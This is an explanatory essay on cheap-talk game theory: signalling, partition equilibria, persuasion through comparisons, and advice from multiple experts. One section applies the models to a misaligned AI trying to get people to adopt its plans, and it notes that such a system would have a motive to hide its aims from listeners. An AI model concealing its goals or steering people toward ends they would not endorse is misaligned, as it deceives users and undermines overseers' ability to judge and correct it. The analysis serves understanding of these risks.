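# Cheap talk, costly signals and credibility when a persuader's interests diverge

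## What is cheap talk, and why do the speaker's interests matter?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and that the listener cannot check. A salesman's praise for a car and a friend's opinion of a restaurant are both cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspect that people share most of what they privately know through such "ordinary, informal talk" rather than through prices, contracts or expensive demonstrations.

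The central model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a well-informed party sends a message to a second party, whose action then determines how well both of them do. When their preferences differ somewhat, the informed party reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their preferences, the more the messages convey, provided the two settle on the most informative pattern of communication available.

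Farrell and Rabin point out that although talk is free, listeners act on it, and their actions matter to the speaker. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake therefore has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin reject two cruder positions that economists had often taken. Some held that free talk is never credible because nothing stops a liar, and others assumed that talking leads people to efficient outcomes.

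### The vocabulary

The speaker knows something and sends a message; the listener hears it and acts. (The technical literature calls them "sender" and "receiver".) The state is whatever fact the speaker knows and the listener does not. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about, so a generous speaker's payoff can rise when the listener does well. The speaker's bias, written b, is the distance between the action the speaker wants and the action best for the listener.

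The listener starts with some probability for each state. When she hears a message, she considers how likely the speaker would have been to send it in each state, and shifts her probabilities towards the states where the speaker was more likely to send it. This is called Bayesian updating, after Bayes' rule, the formula for how far to shift.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, in which neither party could gain by changing only their own strategy and the listener's beliefs are consistent with what the speaker actually does. An equilibrium doesn't have to involve honesty or a good result for anyone.

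### A seller, a friend and a used car

Suppose a used car is good or bad with equal chance, and the buyer cannot tell which. Buying a good one leaves her 2,000 better off. Buying a bad one leaves her 3,000 worse off. If she puts probability p on the car being good, buying is worth

2,000p − 3,000(1 − p) = 5,000p − 3,000

to her on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.6. At her starting belief of 50% she expects to lose 500, so she walks away unless something raises her belief to at least 60%.

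The seller knows the car's condition and tells her that it is good. He earns a commission if she buys and nothing if she does not, whatever the condition. Suppose she took him at his word. Then he would call a bad car good as well, because that wins him the sale. Bayes' rule shows what his statement is worth to a buyer who realises this:

P(car is good, given that he says "good") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

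The two 1s are the probabilities that he says "good" about a good car and about a bad one. Her belief stays at 50%, so she doesn't buy. When the car is good, she misses a gain of 2,000 and he misses his commission, even though he told the truth.

Hints or a hedged recommendation would not help the seller either. If one message made a sale more likely than another, he would send the more effective one in both states, so every message he sends must give the same chance of a sale. If that chance were above zero, each message would have to leave the buyer's belief at 60% or more. But a Bayesian's beliefs, averaged over all the messages she might hear, must equal the 50% she started with. So there is no equilibrium in which she buys, however eloquent the seller is.

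The result changes if a friend who knows cars says the same sentence. He is better off when she is better off, so he says "good" only about good cars. The second 1 in the formula becomes 0, and when he says "good", her belief that the car is good rises to 100%. She buys only the good cars, which is worth 1,000 to her on average, compared with nothing when she deals with the seller.

The same structure appears in a courtroom example that theorists often use. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives a cheap-talk version in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the only equilibrium outcome, she ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

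A speaker whom the listener ignores may still get what he wants. If seven cars in ten were good, the buyer would expect to gain 500 and would buy even if the seller said nothing. The seller's talk would not have caused the sale.

### What changes when one payoff changes

Farrell and Rabin use a hiring example to isolate the role of the speaker's interests. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but her employer does not. The employer wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. In the first version, Sally wants the same match. If her ability is low, she gets a payoff of 1 from the undemanding job and 0 from the demanding one. So she tells the employer the truth, and the employer has good reason to believe her.

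In the second version the demanding job pays better, so a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it instead of 0, and every other payoff stays the same. Her claim to high ability is now uninformative, because she would make it whether or not it was true. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A listener can test a claim by asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

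Their analysis also shows that the buyer may have good reason to ignore even the friend. If she ignores him, he may as well talk at random, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, however closely the parties' interests align.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction about friends. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. On this view, communication can fail because the listener disbelieves the speaker, but not because the listener refuses for no reason to understand plain English. Their argument rests mainly on introspection, though they also think the experiments of their day broadly confirm it. The only careful experiment they knew of on how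 a shared language helps people reveal private information gave mixed support. Still, the distinction between disbelief and refusal to understand seems right. It matters here because the seller's incentives force babbling, whereas between friends it is only one of several possibilities, and a strange one.

### Costly signals and evidence

Cheap talk is one of three kinds of message, and the other two can succeed where the seller's words fail.

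A costly signal is an act that is informative because it is harder or more expensive for those who would be lying. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which studying is harder for less able workers, so a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful. A warranty on the car is a similar signal, because the seller of a bad car would expect to pay for more repairs.

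Verifiable evidence is a message that the listener can check, so the speaker can withhold it but not fake it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes models of this kind as requiring the speaker to tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. For example, if the buyer can confirm a mechanic's report with the garage, the seller can hide the report but cannot make one up.

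Words and symbols alone can be evidence if the reader can check them. A mathematical proof is evidence to a reader who can follow each step, because that reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. If the reader can't follow the proof, the writer's claim to have one is cheap talk.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable evidence as two ends of one scale. In his model, misreporting has a cost, and each further step from the truth adds more to it than the last. A number k scales this cost. At k = 0 the messages are cheap talk, and when the conflict of interest is large they reveal nothing. As k grows without limit, the speaker can no longer lie, though he may stay vague or silent, and the listener ends up learning everything. Kartik argues that most real speakers fall between these extremes because audits catch some lies, falsifying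 accounts takes work, and people dislike lying to some degree.

A speaker who can commit in advance to a reporting rule differs from all three, because the rule fixes what each message means and the speaker can't depart from it later. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result. He wins convictions 60% of the time, even though the judge knows exactly what he wants.

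### What each side knows about the other

The seller fails only because the buyer knows he wants the sale. Most models make the stronger assumption that the speaker's motives are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the buyer glimpses the seller's commission sheet while he is on the telephone. She now knows his motive, but he does not know that she knows it. So the motive is not common knowledge, and he may make a pitch that cannot work.

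The gap makes little difference to a listener who ignores the speaker either way. It matters more when claims come in degrees. In Kartik's model, the speaker almost always overstates, but the listener expects this and adjusts for it, so on average she is not deceived. A speaker who told the plain truth would come off badly, because she would adjust his claim down too. The arrangement works only if both sides expect the same adjustment. An honest reference letter, for example, would undersell the candidate to a reader who assumes all such letters are padded.

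### The argument about a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its users and developers did not intend and would not endorse. The term applies however far those aims are from anyone else's, and whether or not anyone has noticed. The game theory requires only that the system select its messages as though to bring about some outcome, regardless of what, if anything, it experiences.

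An AI's interests can also diverge from a listener's without misalignment. A sales chatbot that follows its owner's instructions may be perfectly aligned with the owner and still have the same conflict of interest with a customer as a car seller does. How much the listener should believe depends on the gap between the action the system is pushing and the action that is best for her.

With a misaligned AI in the seller's place, the car example becomes an argument about the limits of the AI's influence. The AI wants people to adopt some plan. If they know it would argue for the plan whether or not the plan is good for them, they learn nothing from its speech and act as they would have without it. A more intelligent AI could make a better speech, but it could do so for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. So intelligence alone gives an AI little influence over listeners who know that it wants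 something different from what they want.

The logic is valid for cheap talk, and it is surprisingly strong because it holds however clever the speaker is. It applies only to words that listeners cannot check, not to evidence, costly acts or bargains. Even then, it depends on three assumptions.

1. The divergence is large. The seller wants the sale in both states, so his interest has no connection with the car's condition. Where interests overlap in part, some information can get through, as Sobel and Crawford proved. A system whose aims are slightly off could therefore remain worth listening to, and to that extent it would keep some influence.

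2. The listeners know about the divergence. A buyer who mistakes the seller for a friend buys every car he praises, and since he praises all of them she loses 500 on average. His words are the same ones that failed before. An AI's aims may be much harder to read than a salesman's, and a system that wanted to persuade would have a motive to keep them so.

3. The listeners discount correctly. They must ask what the speaker would have said had the truth been otherwise, and adjust their belief by the right amount. Game theory builds this ability into its listeners. Farrell and Rabin, who use the assumption themselves, remark in a footnote that real people seem neither to lie as much nor to question each other's statements as much as the theory suggests they should. If people discount too little, a speaker with a known bias can still move them. If they discount too much, they also throw away good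 advice from speakers who share their interests, which is a real cost if some AI systems turn out to be trustworthy.

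## How much can mere words convey when interests partly diverge?

The car seller wanted a sale whatever the condition of the car, so the buyer could learn nothing about it from what he said. Most advisers have more interests in common with their listeners. A roofer, for example, might inspect a roof and tell its owner how much to spend on it. He would like a somewhat bigger job than the roof needs, but not a much bigger one, because an owner who pays for a new roof when only a few tiles had slipped will complain to him and then to her neighbours. Both of them want more work done when the roof is worse, but he always wants somewhat more than she does.

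Sobel and Crawford built their 1982 model for advisers of this kind. In its standard case, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker sees t and sends a message to the listener, who does not see t and then chooses a number a as her action. The listener loses (a − t)², so her best action equals the state. The speaker loses (a − t − b)², so he always wants an action b higher than the one that is best for her. Doubling a miss quadruples the loss. Both know the setup, including the size of b.

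In the roof example, 1 stands for $10,000 and b is 0.12. The right amount to spend could be anything from $0 to $10,000, and the roofer would always like the owner to spend $1,200 more than that.

### Why full honesty breaks down

Suppose the owner takes the roofer's figure at face value. If the roof needs $4,000 of work, the roofer wants her to spend $5,200, so he says $5,200. She could subtract $1,200 from whatever he says, but once he expects that, he will say $6,400. The lecturer in a 2025 game theory course on MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example from economic policy, in which an adviser who always favours cutting interest rates says that inflation isn't really a problem instead of saying that he loves cutting them.

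Any code that let the owner work out t exactly, whether in words, numbers or tone of voice, would give the roofer a reason to exaggerate. She would spend the right amount for the roof his message indicated, so he could get the amount he wanted by sending the message for a roof $1,200 worse. No fully revealing code can therefore be an equilibrium, however small the bias.

A short argument shows that the messages must be a good deal coarser. Suppose the speaker can induce the listener to take either of two actions, and he uses both. He induces the lower action in low states and the higher action in high states, switching at the state x where the action he wants, x + b, lies halfway between the two. When he induces the lower action, the listener knows that the state is at most x and so chooses an action no higher than x. The lower action is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the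 higher action is equally far above it. Since any two actions the speaker can induce are at least 2b apart, only a finite number fit between 0 and 1, however large his vocabulary or well phrased his message.

### How the intervals come about

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium is a partition, in which the speaker divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. The listener then knows that the state is somewhere in that interval, with every point equally likely, so she chooses the midpoint.

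The speaker's incentives fix the boundaries. Take a boundary at x, with an interval of length L below it and one of length M above it. The midpoints, and so the listener's two actions, are x − L/2 and x + M/2. A speaker whose state is exactly x wants the action x + b. He must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise speakers with states just to one side of x would switch to the other message. With squared losses, indifference means that the two actions are equally far from the one he wants:

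b + L/2 = M/2 − b, so M = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the two intervals were equally long, a speaker at the boundary would always pick the upper one, because its midpoint would be closer to the action he wants. To make him indifferent, the upper interval's midpoint must be 2b higher, so its far end must be 4b higher. A speaker with a slightly lower state wants a slightly lower action and prefers the lower message, while one with a slightly higher state prefers the upper message. Indifference at the boundaries is therefore enough to make every speaker report his interval truthfully.

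The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals, the first of length L,

NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1,

which gives L = [1 − 2N(N − 1)b] / N. The first interval has a positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to test language models and calculates the largest possible number of intervals for four levels of bias. The table adds the interval lengths and the listener's expected loss. Within an interval of length L her expected loss is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so each interval contributes L³/12 to her overall expected loss.

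| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Lengths of the intervals | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The number of intervals is a crude measure of how much the listener learns. At b = 0.08, the shortest of the three intervals covers barely 1% of states, and using only two intervals, split at 0.34, would raise her loss only from 0.0263 to 0.0272. Messages become less useful to her gradually as the bias grows. At b = 0.24, two intervals are still possible, but their lengths are 0.02 and 0.98, so she is hardly better off than with no message.

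At b = 1/4 the first interval shrinks to nothing and only babbling is left. That threshold is low, since a roofer who wants the owner to spend $2,500 too much still agrees with her that a $9,000 roof deserves far more money than a $1,000 roof, but he cannot credibly tell her which one she has. If they tried to split the range at $1,000, she would spend $500 on hearing "minor" and $5,500 on hearing "major". A roofer looking at a $1,000 roof wants her to spend $3,500, which is $2,000 from the higher figure and $3,000 from the lower, so he says "major". The same happens at any other boundary.

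### The roofer at a bias of 0.12

With a bias of $1,200, the roofer can say one of two things. "Minor" means the roof needs less than $2,600 of work, and the owner spends $1,300. "Major" means it needs more than that, and she spends $6,300. If the roof needs exactly $2,600 of work, he wants her to spend $3,800, which is $2,500 from both amounts, so he is indifferent between the two messages.

If the roof needs $2,000 of work, he would like the owner to spend $3,200. If he says "major", she spends $3,100 more than he wants, and if he says "minor", she spends $1,900 less, so he admits that the job is minor. The vagueness of "major" keeps him honest, because he cannot use the word to get a slightly larger job. The owner also learns more when his message goes against his interest, since "minor" narrows the cost to a range of $2,600 and "major" only to a range of $7,400.

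Her expected loss is

0.26³/12 + 0.74³/12 = 0.0015 + 0.0338 ≈ 0.035.

With no message, she would spend $5,000 every time and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If he were fully honest, it would be zero. Two vague words from a man with a known conflict of interest therefore reduce her expected loss by about 58%. Her typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) falls from about $2,900 to about $1,900.

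### Who pays for the bias

The owner spends $1,300 in 26% of cases and $6,300 in the other 74%, which averages $5,000, exactly what the average roof needs. An owner whose roof needed $3,000 will overspend by $3,300 and may well feel cheated, but another whose roof needed $9,500 will underspend by $3,200. In every equilibrium of the model, the average action equals the average state, because each action equals the average of the states that lead to it. So a speaker with a known bias cannot use words to shift the average action in his favor. He can only make the action follow the state more closely, which the listener has reason to welcome.

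The bias hurts the speaker too. His loss is (a − t − b)², and because a − t averages zero, his expected loss equals the listener's plus b². *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses this relation to rank equilibria, since whatever informs the listener better helps both sides equally. For the roofer, b² is 0.0144. His expected loss is about 0.050 when he can say only "minor" or "major", 0.098 if she ignores him, and 0.014 if he is fully honest and she believes him.

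Before he climbs the ladder, then, the roofer would gladly sign a contract to tell the exact truth. Once he has seen the roof, he would want to break the contract, so without it she has no reason to believe an exact figure. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did best with an investigation that revealed only part of the truth, because he only needed to get the judge past her threshold. The roofer cares about the amount, and being vague doesn't change the average amount.

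### Babbling, and the choice among equilibria

All of this describes the equilibrium with the most intervals, but the model also has an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one, where the message conveys no information (babbling). At b = 0.01 there are seven equilibria, and the most informative conveys a close approximation of the truth. The theory alone therefore limits how much words can convey but does not guarantee that they convey anything.

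Economists usually assume the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties do better in it on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this compelling. The speaker already knows the state when he speaks, and in some states he would prefer the babbling outcome. If the roof needs $3,800, the roofer wants her to spend $5,000. She spends exactly that if she ignores him, but $6,300 if she listens.

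Most of game theorists' standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria restrict what the listener may believe when she receives a message that nobody was supposed to send. These methods don't help with cheap talk. Messages don't directly affect payoffs, so a speaker who babbles may as well use every message at random, and then no message is unexpected. Farrell, the co-author of *Cheap Talk*, had proposed a stricter rule under which a listener must sometimes take a new message literally. Chen and colleagues note that in the standard case this rule rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

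An equilibrium passes their own test, the no-incentive-to-separate condition, if the speaker with the lowest possible state likes its outcome at least as well as the one he would get if the listener knew his state. Suppose a roofer finds nothing wrong with a homeowner's roof but wants her to spend $1,200. In the babbling equilibrium, she ignores him and spends $5,000. If she knew the truth, she would spend nothing, which he would prefer because it is closer to $1,200, so babbling fails. In the equilibrium where she listens to "minor" and "major", he says "minor" and she spends $1,300. That is only $100 more than he wants, so this equilibrium passes.

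In the standard case, an equilibrium passes the test if its first interval is no longer than 4b. If the interval is longer, then by the formula for L an equilibrium with one more interval also exists. So only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes, and Chen and colleagues prove the same for a wider class of preferences.

Chen and colleagues' best argument for the test is that it follows from small, realistic additions to the model. One version adds a small chance that the speaker always tells the truth and a small chance that the listener believes whatever she hears. Another adds a small penalty for lying, as in Kartik's model. In both versions, as the additions shrink towards zero, the equilibria settle on ones that pass the test. The proofs assume that a speaker with a higher state never sends a lower message. Without that assumption, the argument from honest and credulous people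 fails, and Chen and colleagues say that in a version with finitely many states and messages it then rules out nothing.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, similarly assume that both players use monotonic strategies, so that higher messages go with higher states and higher actions. Under a standard regularity condition, only one equilibrium survives when the players repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some alternative. Players also reach this equilibrium if they keep choosing best replies to each other.

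This is a mild assumption if people start from the ordinary meaning of words, as Farrell and Rabin argue, since "major" already means more than "minor". So there is a fair case for treating the largest number of intervals as the prediction as well as the upper limit, although it depends on how people read words and not on the payoffs alone. Experiments are needed to test whether real speakers and listeners reach that number.

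### What the ceiling depends on

The result concerns a single message over a reliable channel. Blume and colleagues study what happens when some messages are replaced by random ones and the listener cannot tell which. Surprisingly, this can reduce her expected loss. At b = 0.1, a reliable channel allows two intervals with a boundary at 0.3, and her expected loss is 37/1200. If one message in 126 is replaced, an equilibrium with three intervals becomes possible, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32, and her expected loss falls to 36/1200. A message that means "very low" might now be an error, so she chooses 0.10 instead of the interval's midpoint, 0.02. The speaker wants a higher action than she does, so this gives him less reason to exaggerate.

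Such noise can let some information through even when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, where reliable words convey nothing. But Blume and colleagues cite a proof that the listener's expected loss cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3, even if the two parties pass their messages through an impartial mediator. At b = 0.12 that limit is 0.0352, and plain talk comes within a tenth of a percent of it. At b = 0.3 the limit is 0.07, compared with 0.083 for babbling. The exact threshold of 1/4 is therefore specific to the simplest way of talking, but the broader finding that a large known bias stops information from getting through holds up.

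Communication can also be imprecise when b is small. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) removes the bias, so that speaker and listener agree on the ideal action in every state and differ only in how much they mind each kind of mistake. A surveyor whom clients blame for leaks but never for waste might be such a speaker. In the paper's worked example, the listener minds overshooting and undershooting equally, while the speaker minds overshooting half as much as undershooting. Each interval in a partition equilibrium is then twice as long as the one below it, so the top interval covers at least half of the range, however many intervals there are.

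An honest equilibrium also exists in that example, but every equilibrium becomes coarse if the speaker observes the state with even the slightest error. Dilmé finds the same when the two parties also differ by an arbitrarily small bias. The usual summary of Sobel and Crawford's result, that talk becomes precise as interests converge, therefore holds only if the parties agree on how bad different mistakes are as well as on the goal.

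The derivation also assumes throughout that the listener knows b. She can read "major" as a range from $2,600 to $10,000 only because she knows that the roofer wants $1,200 too much. An owner who thought the roofer wanted only $400 too much would expect finer distinctions from him and would overestimate how informative his words were.

The limit on how much words can convey may not hold outside the roofer's case, where there is one quantity to report and no competing adviser. An adviser who has to compare the roof with the gutters might convey more, as might two advisers with opposite biases.

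## Can an openly biased speaker still persuade by words alone?

Suppose a shop sells two products, A and B, and the salesman earns the same commission on either. Only he knows what each is worth to the buyer. As far as she knows, the two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She can also keep her money, which is worth 0.6 to her. If he says nothing, she expects 0.5 from each product and buys neither.

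Suppose the seller says "A is better". The larger of two such values averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, so if the buyer believes him, she expects 2/3 from A and buys it. She knows that he wants a sale whatever the products are worth, but he gains nothing by naming the wrong one, because "B is better" would have sold B just as surely. He gains nothing by naming the right one either, but even a slight dislike of lying or of complaints would give him a reason to tell the truth.

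Being able to speak takes the seller from never making a sale to always making one. The buyer also gains 0.067 on average, about half of the 0.139 she would gain if she could see both values herself. But in 36% of cases even the better product is worth less than 0.6, and she would have done better not to buy. The seller never tells her this because he would lose the sale.

This example simplifies one in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010). In the paper's version, only the buyer knows what her alternative is worth, and it too could be anything from 0 to 1. The seller's comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Comparing more products makes the seller more persuasive, since the best of three is worth 3/4 on average.

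If an AI would be content with any one of several plans, people who know that it wants one of them adopted could still learn from it which plan is best, and might adopt one they would otherwise have refused.

### Slanted comparisons

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a speaker who knows about two or more matters can always say something informative if his preferences are common knowledge and do not depend on the facts. This holds even when he cares much more about one matter than another.

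In one example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network profits when viewers think either scandal is serious, but because it is partisan, the first counts four times as much. If viewers took "the first scandal is worse" at face value, the network would always say it. Viewers who know the slant can interpret the messages differently. The equilibrium below assumes that each scandal is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

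| What the network plays up | Viewers' estimate of the first scandal | Viewers' estimate of the second | Network's payoff (4 × first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| The first scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| The second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

Playing up the first scandal barely changes viewers' opinion of it and makes them considerably less interested in the second. The two effects cancel because the network has more at stake in the first scandal, so it has no reason to misreport. Viewers learn mostly about the second scandal.

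The network's payoff is 2.5 in every row. It could use finer comparisons to tell viewers almost everything except the total it cares about, so talking would inform them without benefiting the network. The salesman did better because his buyer needs only one good product, and a comparison makes one product look better and the other worse. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that speakers who, like the salesman, prefer listeners to hold extreme rather than middling estimates gain from talking, whatever the facts are.

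A defence lawyer can be another such speaker. Suppose some jurors care whether the defendant did it, others care whether he deserves punishment, and a conviction needs both groups. In the simplest version, each group votes to convict half the time and 25% of trials end in conviction. If the lawyer credibly says whether the prosecution's case is weaker on guilt or on punishment, the conviction rate falls to 22%. The jurors are better informed but worse off on average, because those who now acquit block convictions that the others wanted. Such talk cannot make a single listener worse off on average if that listener understands the speaker.

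### When the speaker has a favorite

The salesman could easily be honest because his commissions were equal. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) ask how much any speaker whose preferences are fixed and known can gain from cheap talk. One of their examples is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if she is at least 75% sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 0 if nothing passes, 1 if the first reform passes and 2 if the second does, regardless of which is good.

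If she followed its advice blindly, it would always recommend the second reform. But it can recommend the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when it is bad. Her belief on hearing "pass the second" is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

When the think tank recommends the second reform, the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and not, and she passes it half the time. The think tank values that reform at 2, so its expected payoff is 2 × 1/2 = 1. It recommends the first reform only when that reform is good, so she always passes it, and the think tank again gets 1. Because both messages give the same payoff, the think tank has no reason to change when it sends each one, and it does better than the 0 it would get without talk.

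The speaker makes his favorite message less informative until he is no longer tempted to misuse it, which Lipnowski and Ravid call degrading self-serving information. They prove that he can reach a payoff higher than he would get by staying silent if, and only if, some truthful way of reporting would give him at least that payoff even after its least welcome message. He can make overly favorable news less informative, but doing the same to bad news doesn't raise his payoff from the other messages. Full honesty would give the think tank either 1 or 2, so the most it can get is 1.

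If the think tank could commit to the same reporting pattern, its average payoff would be 5/3, because the undecided lawmaker could pass the second reform whenever the think tank recommended it. Without that commitment, she has to reject the second reform half the time when the think tank recommends it, so that it has no incentive to recommend that reform dishonestly.

The example is weak as a prediction because an undecided lawmaker has no reason of her own to choose odds of one half over any others. The result is better read as the most that such a speaker could get. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's buyer doesn't need to toss a coin, because the seller doesn't know her alternative, so from his perspective a better opinion of a product always makes a sale somewhat more likely.

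### Two advisers

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's setting, in which a modestly biased expert reports on one quantity, by having the listener consult two experts in turn. Consulting both rather than one always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, explains that the listener uses the conflict between the experts to make each a check on the other. Suppose the roofer with the $1,200 bias speaks first, followed by an inspector from the owner's insurer who wants her to spend $1,200 less than the roof needs. The owner knows that the inspector would like to lower even an honest figure, so she ignores his objection unless he names a figure at least $2,400 lower.

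Suppose the roof needs $4,000 and the inspector would like her to spend $2,800. If the roofer says $4,000, the highest alternative the inspector can get her to accept is $1,600. That is as far from $2,800 as $4,000 is, so he gains nothing by objecting. If the roofer says $5,200 instead, the inspector can name $2,800 and she spends that, which leaves the roofer worse off than telling the truth would have.

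The scheme fails at the ends of the range. If the roof needs only $500 and the roofer says $1,700, the inspector would have to name a figure below zero for the listener to heed it. Krishna and Morgan therefore find no equilibrium in which the listener always learns everything, but they show that a longer debate, in which experts can rebut each other, may make this possible.

When there is more than one quantity to report, experts don't need to check each other. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two experts can generally reveal everything in this case, however large their conflicts with the listener. Suppose a homeowner needs work on her roof and her gutters, and a roofer and a gutter fitter have each inspected both. Each wants her to overspend on his own trade but has no bias about the other, so she asks the roofer about the gutters and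 the gutter fitter about the roof.

When two biased experts advise a listener about several quantities, each expert has some combination of those quantities on which he and the listener agree, and she relies on him for that alone. Together, their two answers tell her everything she wants to know unless both experts are biased in exactly the same direction. Miura adds that the result is fragile when the experts speak in turn, and others have shown that it depends on the quantities having no upper or lower limit.

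### How collusion undoes it

These results show only that no expert gains by changing his own message while the other's stays fixed. They don't rule out gains from collusion. Suppose the roofer and the gutter fitter each want the owner to spend $1,200 too much on his own trade, and they agree to exaggerate each other's work by $600. The roofer is now $600 short of what he wants on the roof and $600 over on the gutters. With squared losses, each expert loses half as much as he would if both told the truth. The owner overspends by $1,200 in total, and she can't catch them by comparing their answers because she asked them about different things.

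But the deal is not secure. Once the roofer has exaggerated how much work the gutters need, the gutter fitter does best by telling the truth about the roof, since he never wanted the customer to overspend there. So the two need a way to enforce the deal, such as a payment, future business or a look at what the other wrote.

Experts who seem opposed may also find a deal that suits them both. In Miura's example, two experts disagree about how heavily to tax alcohol. If the only question is the total, one expert's gain is the other's loss. If whisky and wine are taxed separately, both experts may prefer a wine tax that is too low combined with a whisky tax that is too high. Miura finds that a listener who is stricter about when to accept one expert's contradiction of the other can still get the truth from experts who speak in turn, provided that their biases point in sufficiently different directions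 and the listener knows those directions.

### A new reading of old facts

So far every speaker has known something the listener did not. A persuader can also interpret facts the listener already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyzes this case, in which the persuader supplies a "model", a rule for interpreting the data.

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the chance is the same for every company, she should estimate a 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, her estimate rises to 80%.

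The investor compares the two readings by how probable each makes the record she has seen. Under a single fixed chance, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the persuader's reading, it is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. She adopts his reading because it fits five times better, even though the single fixed chance is the truth in this example. Random data nearly always contain some pattern that fits better than the truth.

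An investor who knows the persuader's motive can still be persuaded, because she can check for herself that his interpretation fits the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't discount an interpretation because a biased person proposed it, but they report that their main results hold if listeners require a better fit from more biased persuaders. In this example, the investor would accept his interpretation even if she required it to fit three times better than her own.

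The investor overlooks that the persuader chose his reading after seeing the record, and that he could have drawn the line elsewhere. Schwartzstein and Sunderam drop the assumption that the listener has every possible reading in mind, with a probability for each, before anyone speaks. Suppose she had thought there was one chance in ten that the entrepreneur changed after the second company, and nine in ten that nothing changed. The record alone would then have raised the first possibility to 36% and her forecast to 65%. The persuader's speech would have added nothing, since he would have made it whether or not the entrepreneur had changed. In *Tailored Stories*, a later extension to persuaders who may not know what the listener will observe, Aina accordingly calls the listener "boundedly rational".

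Even this listener won't accept every story. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants a client to buy a fund that did well last year. The client believes that 20% of funds are good, and that good funds do well 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. So he expects 35% of funds to do well and thinks this one is 43% likely to be good, but he will buy only if that likelihood is at least 50%. If the broker claims that only good funds ever do well, the claim implies that at most 20% of funds do well. The client rejects it because it fits last year's result worse than his own view does. The broker's best story is that good funds always do well and bad ones do so 18.75% of the time. This also implies that 35% of funds do well, so the client accepts it, raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.20/0.35, or 57%, and buys.

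An interpretation that fits the data well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. When persuaders compete, each has to offer a better fit than the last, and the listener tends to end up near where she started. Conflict between rival experts helped the listener find the truth, but here competition can stop her from learning from data she would have read correctly on her own.

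### Where words still fail

A speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can persuade a rational listener who knows his motive only if at least two different messages serve him equally well. This can happen even when only one quantity is in question. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who knows how much of an asset an investor should hold and earns a fee on every trade. He can credibly tell her whether to hold more or less than the midpoint of the likely range, because he earns as much when she buys as when she sells.

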